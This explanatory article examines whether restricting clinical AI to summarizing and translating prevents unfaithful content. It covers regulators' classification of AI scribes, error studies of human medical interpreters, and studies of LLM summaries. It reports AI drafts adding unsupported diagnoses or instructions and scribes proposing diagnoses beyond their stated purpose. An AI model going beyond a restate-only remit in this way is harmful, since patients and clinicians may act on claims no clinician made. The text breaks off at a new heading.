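# Can restricting an AI to summarizing and translating prevent unfaithful clinical content?

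## Restricting an AI to restating a source

Hospitals and clinics use large language models, the type of AI behind general-purpose chatbots, for much of their routine writing, such as shortening long charts, drafting discharge letters, turning recorded consultations into notes and translating instructions for patients. Many hospitals, developers and regulators treat this work as safer than giving medical advice, and some of them permit nothing else. Under such a *restate-only restriction*, the AI may only summarize or translate a text or conversation, called its *source*. The reasoning is that an AI limited to restating cannot add anything new, so if a clinician is responsible for the source, everything that reaches the patient should come from a clinician.

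An invented case helps to test that reasoning. An 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat is going home from hospital. Her doctor has written a page of instructions in English, with these lines among them:

- Take apixaban 5 mg twice a day.
- Do not take ibuprofen.
- Have a blood test for your kidneys in one week.
- Go to the emergency department if your stools turn black.

Further down, the page lists the visiting hours and the price of parking. Apixaban prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. Ibuprofen adds to that risk, and black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. The woman reads Spanish and very little English, so a nurse asks an AI for a short summary of the page in plain Spanish. Hospital policy allows the AI to do this but forbids it to give advice.

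### What counts as an error

The summary is *faithful* if everything in it is also in the source, with the meaning unchanged. The table shows several ways it can be unfaithful, with the Spanish translated back into English.

| Line in the AI's summary | Line on the doctor's page | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Take apixaban 5 mg twice a day | The same | None |
| You may take paracetamol for pain | No such line | Addition |
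| Take apixaban 5 mg once a day | Twice a day | Distortion |
| You may take ibuprofen | Do not take ibuprofen | Distortion |
| No line about a blood test | Blood test in one week | Omission |

An *addition*, also called an extrinsic error or, loosely, a hallucination, is a claim that the source does not support. A *distortion*, also called an intrinsic error or a substitution, is a claim from the source that the output changes. Additions and distortions together are *commission errors*. An *omission* is information that the output should include but does not. Any of these errors is *clinically consequential* if reviewers judge that it could change a diagnosis, a treatment or what the patient does. Dropping the "not" before ibuprofen clearly qualifies, while giving a wrong visiting hour does not.

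Omissions are harder to count than other errors because someone has to decide what the output should include. A full translation should include everything, but a summary has to leave things out. It can drop the price of parking, for example, but most clinicians would want it to keep the blood test. Two careful nurses might disagree about many details that fall between those examples, so the number of omissions in a summary depends partly on who decided what mattered.

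It can also be unclear what counts as an addition. Suppose the summary includes "apixaban, a medicine that thins your blood", but the doctor didn't write the explanation. On a strict reading, the explanation is an addition. But the nurse asked for plain language, which almost requires explanations like this. Two studies that treat them differently will report different error rates for the same output.

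The case also has two steps, so it matters which text counts as the source. If the AI first writes an English summary that omits the blood test and then translates that summary perfectly, the translation is faithful to the summary, but the woman still does not learn about the test. For her, the source in both steps is the doctor's page.

A faithful restatement can still be wrong. If the cardiologist had settled on 2.5 mg of apixaban and the junior doctor typed 5 mg, a perfect Spanish translation would give the woman the wrong dose, and an AI that silently corrected the figure would break the rule. The paracetamol line, by contrast, may well be sound advice for her, but it is unfaithful. At best, the restriction makes the output as good as the source. In practice the result may be slightly worse, because a person who sees only the summary can't see the rest of the chart, where a note of the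 cardiologist's decision might have exposed the mistake.

### Why the restriction is attractive

There is a reasonable case for restricting an AI to restating a source. To answer "which painkiller can I take?", an AI must rely on its training and on facts about the patient that it may not have. If it only has to restate the doctor's page, the information it needs is already in the text.

A restatement is also easier to check than medical advice. A reviewer only has to compare it with the source, whereas judging advice takes medical knowledge, and two competent doctors may still disagree. Checking a translation does require someone who reads both languages, which is a problem on a ward that uses the AI because nobody there reads Spanish. Since the AI isn't asked for a diagnosis, decisions stay with people who are trained to make them and accountable for them. The rule of accuracy that binds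 professional medical interpreters is a precedent for this restriction.

These arguments show that a faithful output is possible and that a careful reader could find the errors in an unfaithful one. They don't show how often the AI departs from the source or how often readers check its output carefully. Both may depend a good deal on how the hospital or developer imposes the restriction.

### Permitted use, instruction and design

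A restriction by *permitted use* is a statement of what a product is for, which the manufacturer puts on the label or the hospital puts in a policy. It limits what the seller may claim and what the nurse may use the software to do, but the software itself may be the same as software that gives advice.

A restriction by *instruction* is text sent to the model with the source, such as "use only the text provided". It can influence the output, but the model still composes every sentence afresh, and other instructions can conflict with the restriction. NHS England, which leads the English health service, warns buyers about this in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Many products let clinicians type their own requests for how a note should look, and these requests may unintentionally produce output beyond the product's purpose, such as a prompt to take some action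 or feedback on the clinician's performance. NHS England therefore wants suppliers to explain what guardrails they have against requests for diagnoses, especially if a product is not registered as a medical device.

A restriction by *design* limits what the software can produce. The software might only be able to copy passages from the source, or it might have to link each statement to the passage that supports it. NHS England suggests that buyers ask whether a product's summaries are extractive (taken directly from the transcript) or abstractive (combining information into new text). Copying would preserve the apixaban dose, but the software could still omit the line about the blood test. Copying is also of little use for the second half of the nurse's request, because a Spanish translation can reuse almost none of the English text. The software could still link each Spanish sentence to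 an English one, which would help a reader find errors but would not prevent them.

A product may have all of these limits or only the first. A supplier that says its software "only summarizes" may be referring only to the label.

### How regulators classify software that summarizes

Medical-device law depends largely on the purpose a manufacturer claims for a product, so regulators deal mainly with permitted use. Recently they have focused mostly on *AI scribes*, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. British officials call these "ambient voice technology".

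In April 2025 NHS England advised that a scribe that used generative AI to summarize was likely to be a medical device. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), took a different position on 29 July 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that solely summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. According to *AVT* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve, the MHRA was clarifying how it applies existing law, not changing its approach. NHS England has since revised its guidance to refer readers to the MHRA on this question.

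The MHRA works through nine examples. Five are not devices:

- a scribe that produces a transcript
- a scribe that produces a summary
- a product that sorts information from the consultation into structured fields, such as a medication list
- a product that suggests billing or diagnostic codes for terms that somebody actually spoke
- a product that drafts a discharge summary or letter, if need be with material from the patient's record

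The reasons are nearly always the same: documentation is an administrative task, a clinician reviews and edits the draft, and the manufacturer does not intend the product to supply information "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". The discharge letter is closest to the case of the woman with the irregular heartbeat, at least up to the Spanish translation.

The other four examples are devices. The first is a scribe that offers "generated insights" that include possible diagnoses. The second is an agent that decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them, and the third is a product that suggests diagnoses for a report. The fourth is a scribe that functions identically to the plain summarizer, but it is a device solely because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". Since these two products would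 make the same mistakes, a product's legal status does not indicate how faithful its summaries are.

The MHRA supports its position by comparison with software that reproduces a medical text in digital form, which is not a device, however useful the text may be to a doctor. The agency reasons in much the same way about software that summarizes a meeting of clinical experts. The comparison is weakest on faithfulness, because a language model, unlike a scanner, can write a sentence that was never in the source. The MHRA calls hallucination "a well-known behaviour of GenAI" and expects manufacturers to reduce the risk by design first, with warnings as the last resort. But it also holds that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. An AI scribe that writes down a diagnosis nobody mentioned can therefore remain outside device law, as long as its manufacturer did not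 intend that and made no medical claims.

A supplier's duties depend on whether its scribe is classed as a medical device. The manufacturer of a device must monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and devices in the middle and higher risk classes need certification from an outside body. Suppliers of non-device scribes don't have these duties, but they must still meet NHS clinical safety standards, which cover every digital product in the service. Clinicians carry much of the remaining responsibility. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA to hospital leaders, states that users must still review, validate and approve what a scribe generates before anyone relies on it for care.

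Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) has adopted nearly the same examples with one stricter condition. A non-device product that drafts a discharge letter must not determine what is relevant in the patient's record or assign clinical significance to any of it. Read literally, this condition is very hard for a summarizer to meet, because leaving out a line means treating it as less important than the lines that stay. The TGA also has some evidence that scribes' output can go beyond their stated purpose. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* quotes an agency report in which developers maintained that their scribes only summarize, while users reported that the products "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options". These user reports give no rate.

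The US Food and Drug Administration is somewhat more permissive. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. In guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued earlier that month, the FDA (2026) lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the functions that meet the criterion on recommendations. Such software is not a device if it also meets the other three.

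The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to revise and finalize. This policy does not cover software that analyzes the image itself or draws on information that nobody can verify. The MHRA, by contrast, classes products that suggest diagnoses as devices.

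The FDA is stricter about who the software is for. Software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The Spanish summary is for a patient, and "do not take ibuprofen" is a recommendation, but it is less clear whether it is the software's recommendation or still the doctor's. None of the FDA's examples covers translation, and the MHRA's guidance does not mention it. The TGA uses the word for turning conversations "into written records", which probably does not mean translating between languages. The device regulators therefore offer little direct guidance on the translation half of the nurse's request, although a separate US rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical text.

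The FDA may yet move towards a test that gives more weight to errors. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI that would rank software by how directly it steers or takes action and by how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, software for patients may rank as riskier because patients cannot check its output, while documentation tools may fall outside device regulation. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, it does not settle which functions are devices.

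The British position could also change. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported at the end of August that the patient body Healthwatch England had found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. None of the 27 scribes in use came under device regulation. In October, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reported that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

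The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, announced an investigation into scribes on 6 August 2026, eight days after the MHRA published its guidance. On its page for *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, HSSIB says that hospitals are adopting scribes faster than anyone is coming to understand the safety implications, and that published work has concentrated on efficiency. It also doubts that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents are mature enough to reveal new risks, so a low count of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. The investigation covers acute hospital care for adults. It will ask how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, what the risks are, and who believes they are accountable for them. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

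## Errors of human medical interpreters

Human medical interpreters, like an AI restricted to summarizing and translating, are supposed to only restate what others say. For more than twenty years, researchers have recorded what speakers say, compared it with what reaches the listener through an interpreter, and counted the differences. This tests the restriction more directly than waiting for incident reports. Interpreters forget and mishear in ways that software may not, so their error rates don't predict an AI's. But the studies show how often people depart from a speaker's words even when they know the rule and most of them are trying to follow it. The studies also provide a widely used way to classify the errors.

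### The interpreters' rule

In the United States the rule comes from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a professional body. Its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) contains 32 standards, the first of which is that the interpreter "renders all messages accurately and completely, without adding, omitting, or substituting". This applies even to remarks that seem redundant, irrelevant or rude. A related ethical principle is that interpreters should refrain from counselling and advising. Together they closely resemble the hospital policy in the case of the woman going home with apixaban. The profession also supports the rule. When NCIHC surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people on its draft, more than 90% approved almost every standard.

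The standards allow less simplification than the nurse requested from the AI. If a doctor says "anticoagulant", the interpreter should use the equivalent Spanish term, if there is one, and not a simpler explanation. An interpreter who doubts that the patient will understand may ask the doctor to rephrase, but the doctor would have to supply the phrase "a medicine that thins your blood".

Interpreters may also speak for themselves, as long as everyone can tell when they do. An interpreter who asks a question because they haven't understood something tells both sides that the question is their own. An interpreter who drops an important word corrects the mistake as soon as possible. If a doctor prescribes a pill to a patient who is fasting for religious reasons, the interpreter may point out the conflict. A written summary that mixes an AI's explanations with a doctor's instructions doesn't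 show the patient which words came from the doctor.

### Five kinds of error

One of the most cited counts of interpreters' errors is from 2003, when Flores and colleagues taped and transcribed 13 paediatric visits in which somebody interpreted between English and Spanish. Some were hospital interpreters, and others were *ad hoc* interpreters, people not trained in interpreting who speak both languages, such as a relative or a nurse. The researchers found 396 errors, an average of about 31 per visit, and sorted them into five categories.

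Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) later used the same categories for adult patients in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*. The examples in the table come from their transcripts, with the Spanish translated into English. The percentages come from the 2003 study and add up to 99% because of rounding.

| Category | What the interpreter does | Example | Share of the 396 errors |
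|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a word or phrase | A clinician mentions that the patient has no infection and then asks about his surgery. The interpreter passes on only the part about surgery. | 52% |
| False fluency | Uses an incorrect word or phrase | A blood pressure of "one hundred over sixty" becomes 100 over 610. | 16% |
| Substitution | Replaces a phrase with one that means something else | "They gave me a medicine" becomes "they changed her medicine". | 13% |
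| Editorialization | Adds a personal opinion | A patient has never seen an eye doctor. The interpreter remarks that this "doesn't make sense for diabetes". | 10% |
| Addition | Adds something nobody said | A patient says that he can't hear well and that his ears feel plugged on some days. The interpreter adds that he is deaf. | 8% |

The category of false fluency covers vocabulary errors, including the use of words that don't exist. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives the example of a speaker who calls an ear an "ear-o" because they can't remember the Spanish word, "oreja".

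Flores and colleagues judged that 63% of the errors had potential clinical consequences, or about 19 per visit. Interpreters left out the dose, frequency and duration of antibiotics. One told a parent to spread hydrocortisone cream over an infant's entire body, when the doctor had meant only the rash on the face. Another told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into both of her child's ears. Even among hospital interpreters, about half of the errors had potential consequences. The study covered only 13 visits, so one or two bad interpreters could have shifted these percentages considerably.

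### Training and the lack of it

In 2012 Flores and a partly different team published a larger study. Over 30 months they taped 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted in 20 of the visits and ad hoc interpreters in 27, while the other 10 had no interpreter. The team counted 1,884 errors, or about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% of them had potential clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, but it was about as high with ad hoc interpreters (22%) as with no interpreter (20%).

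*Bridging the Language Gap in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports 396 errors across 57 visits, but the error count comes from the 2003 study and the visit count from the 2012 study. This implies about seven errors per visit, when the rate in the 2003 study was about 31. Each number is correct on its own, so a reader could find the mistake only by checking the original studies.

Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less training. Of the better-trained group's errors, 2% had potential consequences, compared with 12% of the other group's. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of one potentially consequential error every four visits for the better-trained group and four per visit for the other. Years of experience had no significant association with errors. The study was observational, so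 interpreters with longer training may have differed in other ways, and the comparison split only 20 visits between the two groups.

Healthcare providers make some of the errors counted in studies of medical interpreting. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023), in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, review a study in which providers committed much of the false fluency even in visits with a hospital interpreter. The interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone in 58% of these cases and didn't correct the provider in the other 42%.

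The study that comes closest to testing a restriction by instruction is *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* (Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recorded 20 emergency-department interviews in Tehran with patients who spoke Azeri but no Persian. They asked the bilingual relative each patient had brought to translate everything without omitting or adding anything. Two Azeri-speaking physicians then listened for errors, and both counted 41 additions and only 14 omissions, although omissions are usually more common.

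Relatives made 34 of the 41 additions when speaking to the doctor on the patient's behalf. Those who lived with the patient made significantly more of them. Labaf and colleagues suggest that these relatives knew more about the illness and so had more to add, and that some relatives noticed they had forgotten a phrase and filled the gap. Neither explanation is certain, since only five of the 20 patients lived apart from the relative who interpreted. Some of the additions may have been true and useful, but a doctor who speaks no Azeri would have taken them for the patient's own words.

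### Trained interpreters in routine and intensive care

In a 2011 study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, researchers aimed to measure interpreting under the most favourable conditions. They recorded 16 trained and experienced interpreters and 38 patients who had common chronic illnesses and already knew their clinic. The patients spoke Cantonese, Mandarin, Somali, Spanish or Vietnamese. The researchers counted *alterations*, a more neutral word than errors. Even under these conditions, 31% of the utterances that the interpreters had to pass on contained an alteration. Only 5% of the alterations were clinically significant, with potential consequences for evaluation or treatment.

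Nápoles and colleagues found similar figures in 32 visits to a public primary care clinic in California in 2005. Interpreters inaccurately interpreted 30% of the segments of continuous speech, an average of 27 errors per visit. The rate was 25% for professionals in the room, 23% for professionals by video and 54% for ad hoc interpreters, who in this study were four adult children of patients and one untrained nurse. The professionals had taken a 40-hour course and passed a written and oral examination.

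Ad hoc interpreters also answered questions that the clinician had asked the patient, which the five original categories didn't cover well. They did this in 16% of their segments, against 1% for professionals. In one exchange, a clinician asked how often a patient had chest pain, and the interpreter replied, without asking her, that she had been having it for a week.

Two internists rated 7.1% of all the errors in these visits as moderately or highly significant. In one highly significant error, the doctor said the patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol (paracetamol) tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four, which could bring the daily dose to 6 grams. In another case, a patient reported shortness of breath and said his chest did not hurt, but the interpreter told the doctor that he had chest pain.

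It is less clear whether professionals avoid serious errors of this kind. Moderately or highly significant errors made up 3% of all errors with professionals in the room, 7% with professionals on video and 8% with ad hoc interpreters, but these differences could be due to chance. Nápoles and colleagues describe the adjusted odds as significantly lower for professionals in the room than for ad hoc interpreters, but the interval they give runs from −1.05 to 0.92. An odds ratio can't be negative, so these figures are presumably logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, zero means no difference, and the interval includes zero.

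Interpreters alter more of what is said when the conversation is harder. Pham and colleagues (2008) studied ten intensive-care conferences in which clinicians were likely to discuss the end of a patient's life with the family. The conferences took place in two Washington State hospitals, and the interpreters were state-certified, according to Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008). The newsletter article *How effective is communication in the ICU* reports that the interpreters altered 322 of 583 passages (55%). The rate was similar for clinicians' speech (54%) and families' speech (58%).

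The rate was higher still in a study of hospital rounds with Spanish-speaking families, which Dunbar summarizes for the medical digest JournalFeed. Interpreters altered 72% of 529 segments, most often by omitting something. The alterations had a negative effect, such as the loss of biomedical information, in 29% of segments. The number of alterations varied with how many sentences the clinicians spoke before pausing.

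That suggests memory is part of the problem. Two studies reviewed by Kwan and colleagues also suggest this. Interpreters in those studies made fewer errors when they spoke almost simultaneously with the speaker and did not have to remember long stretches of speech.

### Why the share of consequential errors varies so much

| Study | Setting | Interpreters | Errors or alterations | Share judged consequential |
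|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues, 2003 | 13 paediatric visits | Hospital and ad hoc | 31 per visit | 63% |
| Flores and colleagues, 2012 | 57 paediatric emergency visits | Professional, ad hoc or none | 33 per visit | 18% |
| Best-case study, 2011 | Routine care of 38 known patients | Trained and experienced | 31% of utterances | 5% |
| Nápoles and colleagues | 32 adult primary care visits | Professional and ad hoc | 27 per visit, 30% of segments | 7% |
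| Labaf and colleagues | 20 emergency interviews | Relatives | About 3 per interview | About 35% |

The studies mostly agree on how often interpreters depart from what people say. Three found between 27 and 33 errors per visit, and the two in routine adult care found departures in about 30% of the speech. The exception is the Tehran study, whose interviews lasted only about 15 minutes and whose reviewers identified errors by ear. The studies disagree mostly about how many of the errors matter.

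Much of the difference may come from which errors researchers count. Flores and colleagues counted any error with potential consequences. Nápoles and colleagues rated errors on four levels (insignificant, mildly, moderately and highly significant), and their 7% covers only the top two. The average rating was 1.67. If the scale runs from 1 to 4, the internists must have rated roughly half of all errors as mildly significant. Including those would raise the share from 7% to about 60%, almost the same as the 63% reported in 2003.

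The definition can't fully explain the difference, because the 2012 study also counted potential consequences and found 18%. The settings and the people also differed. In the best-case study, the patients had chronic conditions and their clinic already knew them, so a doctor could often have noticed if an interpreter garbled the history. A doctor who meets a sick child for the first time in an emergency department depends much more on what the parent says. By that reasoning, the 2012 study should have found a higher share than the 2003 study of clinic visits, but it found a lower one. The small size of the 2003 study may be part of the reason.

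Who judges the errors also matters. The two internists in California did not know which type of interpreter they were rating, and they discussed their ratings until they agreed. The two physicians in Tehran worked separately. They agreed almost perfectly on additions and omissions but less well on mistranslations, of which one counted 6 and the other 11. Labaf and colleagues write that about half of the errors were important, but their table gives 22 of 61 for one physician and 23 of 66 for the other, just over a third in each case.

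These percentages are shares of errors, so they depend on how many trivial errors a study records. If a researcher counts every dropped "well" and "you know", the consequential share falls, although patients are no safer. The number of consequential errors per visit is a better guide to risk. It was about 19 in the 2003 study, about 6 in the 2012 study and about 2 in the study by Nápoles and colleagues. As a share of everything said, the rates in the two studies of routine care were similar. About 1.6% of utterances in the best-case study contained a clinically significant alteration, and about 2.1% of segments in California contained a moderately or highly significant error. Published error rates for AI also depend on how errors are counted.

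Omissions made up 65% of the errors in the California visits, but substitutions and additions were more likely to be moderately or highly significant. A patient who isn't told how often to take a medicine may ask, but one who is wrongly told "every four hours" has no reason to.

### Alterations that help

Many scholars of interpreting would object to counting every alteration as an error. The linguist Cecilia Wadensjö classified interpreters' utterances by their relation to the original, using labels such as close, expanded, reduced and summarized renditions, without assuming that each departure was a mistake. Jemina Napier, who studies sign-language interpreters, found that they sometimes make what she calls strategic omissions, deliberately leaving something out so that the rest comes across better.

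The profession's rules are moving somewhat in this direction. NCIHC is revising its code, and the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* is not yet final. In its *Introduction to the Revised Code*, NCIHC asks interpreters to consider the likely outcome of each choice and describes the code as "not a list of rigid rules to be blindly obeyed". The accuracy rule remains, but in NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* it protects the meaning of a message and forbids interpreters to add, omit, distort or substitute "ideas". An interpreter who drops a repeated word probably complies with that version, though not with a literal reading of the 2005 one.

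The recordings support part of the objection. In the best-case study, 95% of alterations had no clinical significance, so a raw count of alterations greatly overstates the danger. Another 4% had a negative effect and 1% a positive one, so most of the alterations that mattered were harmful. In the intensive-care conferences, 93% of the alterations that affected the goals of the meeting hindered them, and 7% furthered them. An interpreter who departs from the speaker's words may well be helping, but these figures suggest that when a change to clinical content has an effect, it is more likely to be harmful.

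It can also be hard for an interpreter to know which changes are harmless. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a study of interpreted dementia assessments, describes a clinician who asked a patient a question from a standard anxiety and depression questionnaire, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter turned it into a statement, "You no longer care about your looks", and the patient said no. The change might not matter in ordinary conversation, but in an assessment the exact question is part of the test, and the clinician could not tell that the patient had answered a different one.

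Interpreters can achieve most of the benefit of silent changes by intervening openly. In an example from NCIHC's draft, a doctor tells a family that a patient will receive "comfort measures only". This could mean an end to curative treatment, a move to hospice care or a focus on pain relief. The interpreter should ask the doctor which is meant rather than guess.

### Matching the categories to those for summaries

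Researchers who study machine summaries use only three categories of error: additions, distortions and omissions. To see how the five categories of interpreter error fit into these three, suppose the doctor tells the woman in person, "Take one apixaban tablet twice a day. If you miss a dose, take it as soon as you remember, but never take two tablets together." The table shows what she might hear from an interpreter, translated back into English.

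| Interpreters' category | What the woman hears | Category for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The whole instruction except "never take two tablets together" | Omission |
| Addition | The whole instruction, plus "take it with food" | Addition (extrinsic) |
| Substitution | "Take one apixaban tablet once a day" | Distortion (intrinsic) |
| Editorialization | The whole instruction, plus "but one a day is plenty at your age" | Addition (extrinsic) |
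| False fluency | "If you long for a dose, take it as soon as you remember" | Distortion (intrinsic) here, but it varies |

The false fluency is the verb "extrañar", which many Spanish speakers use for missing a person but not for missing a dose. It changes the meaning of the sentence, so it counts as a distortion, although the woman may guess what the interpreter meant. If the interpreter had invented a word she could not understand, the effect would be an omission. If the word were clumsy but clear, like "ear-o" said while pointing at the ear, no information would be lost, and a researcher checking a summary for faithfulness would find no error.

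The extra category used by Nápoles and colleagues, in which the interpreter answers for somebody else, does not always correspond to the same type of error either. If the woman asked whether she could drink alcohol with apixaban and the interpreter said yes without consulting the doctor, the answer would be an addition. This error cannot occur in a summary of a written page, but a summary of a consultation can attribute to a patient an answer that the patient never gave.

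The match is worst for omissions, even though both fields use the word. An interpreter has to pass on everything, so researchers can count every missing phrase as an error. By that standard, even a good summary would be full of omissions, because a summarizer has to leave things out. The finding that omissions make up 52% or 65% of interpreters' errors is therefore of little use for judging summaries. It is more relevant to translation, including software that interprets speech, because a translation also has to include everything.

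Additions, substitutions and editorializations are easier to compare because they break the rule for both interpreters and summarizers. They made up 31% of the errors that Flores and colleagues counted in 2003, or about nine per visit.

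## How often AI clinical summaries add, drop or alter claims

Researchers measure the faithfulness of AI summaries much as they measure interpreters' accuracy, and their results vary widely. One team found unsupported claims in 1.5% of sentences, while another, using a broad definition of error, found at least one error in 96.5% of notes. Both teams worked partly from the same set of mock consultations, and the difference comes largely from what they counted and how they reviewed it.

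The error rate depends heavily on whether researchers count sentences or whole summaries. If one of the 20 sentences in the summary for the woman going home with apixaban gives the wrong dose, the error rate is 5% by sentence but 100% by summary.

### Errors per sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, carried out one of the largest sentence-by-sentence checks. They tested 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. With each combination, a large language model wrote notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, looking for sentences in the note that the transcript didn't support and relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis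 or management. The last two columns of the table show the totals divided by 450.

| Error | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Share judged major | Errors per note | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 44% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 17% | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Notes averaged 29 sentences, so even with these low percentages, the doctors found about four major errors for every five notes, most of them omissions. The term "hallucination" here also covers distortions. Fabrications made up 43% of hallucinations, and another 30% were errors of negation, such as dropping the "not" before ibuprofen.

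The pooled rates come from a series of experiments, not a finished product. One combination produced 9 hallucinated sentences in its 25 notes, and another produced 54.

### Errors per summary

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The doctors' notes were about 800 words long, and the summaries were typically 235 words. The prompt told the model not to include any information that wasn't in the note, but only 33% of the summaries were free of errors.

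The older GPT-3.5-turbo reached 10%. The newer model made fewer commission errors. The share of summaries with an inaccuracy fell from 36% to 10%, and the share with a hallucination fell from 64% to 42%. The share with an omission barely changed, from 50% to 47%.

In about a third of its hallucinations (15 of 48), GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had redacted to protect patients' privacy, an error that shouldn't occur with an ordinary chart. Most of the others were about what happens after discharge, such as specialist appointments that nobody had arranged. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the errors averaged 0.57. In the worst one, GPT-4 filled in a redaction and attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

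In two other studies, doctors rated drafts about their own patients. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford, in which a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of hospital stays each night. Doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts and judged that 88% had no potential for harm. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers a commercial scribe that 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used in July and August 2024. The doctors rated 356 notes, usually within a few hours of the visit, and found that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note for a patient with ankle pain included an instruction to start aspirin, which was not the plan.

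The table matches each study's own categories to additions, distortions and omissions as closely as possible.

| Study | System | Outputs reviewed | With an addition | With a distortion | With an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 100 | 42% | 10% | 47% |
| Stanford pilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 2% | 20% | 25% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Commercial scribe, 2024 | 356 | 11.5% | 9.3% | 18% |

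The studies differ in too many ways besides the age of the system to show that newer systems rarely add anything. In the San Francisco study, two reviewers compared every section of each summary with the source. The doctors in the other two studies rated drafts during their ordinary work and may have missed more. The Stanford system also cross-checked its drafts against the chart.

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, provide still looser evidence, because they collected doctors' comments. In August and September 2024, ten doctors in San Diego tried a chart summarizer built into Epic's records system. It ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Their comments on 147 summaries included 71 instances of praise, 46 of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous information. Nobody checked every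 claim, so the true number of errors could be much higher. Some information was missing because the tool could take in only a few notes at a time. In other cases the tool had the information but left it out, as with a patient whom doctors were assessing for a kidney transplant.

One of the five errors concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Kahl and colleagues write that the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", but in the comment they reproduce, the doctor wrote that the cardiology note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate". If the comment is right, the error could have led a doctor to delay needed treatment.

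### Errors by AI scribes

AI scribes work from speech, so they can transcribe a visit incorrectly as well as summarize it incorrectly. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes by having people read aloud 11 scripts based on real visits. The 44 notes contained 127 errors, and 70% of the notes had at least one.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. All seven made errors. Omissions made up 84% of the errors, but only 5% of omissions received one of the top two severity ratings, compared with 19% of hallucinations and 18% of factual inaccuracies. Interpreters in California showed a similar pattern. Because omissions were so common, they still accounted for 60% of the scribes'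 most severe errors.

Four of the seven scribes also recorded a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, once each, usually benign prostatic hyperplasia (an enlarged prostate). A restate-only restriction is meant to exclude such additions.

An AI scribe can also faithfully record an interpreter's mistake. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreter errors, 10 in interpreting the patient's words and 10 in interpreting the clinician's. One scribe reproduced 11 errors in its note, 8 from the patient's side and 3 from the clinician's. The other reproduced 12, with 10 from the patient's side and 2 from the clinician's. This is probably because the scribes relied mainly on the English speech, which included the clinician's own words but only the interpreter's version of the patient's.

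### A census of three commercial scribes

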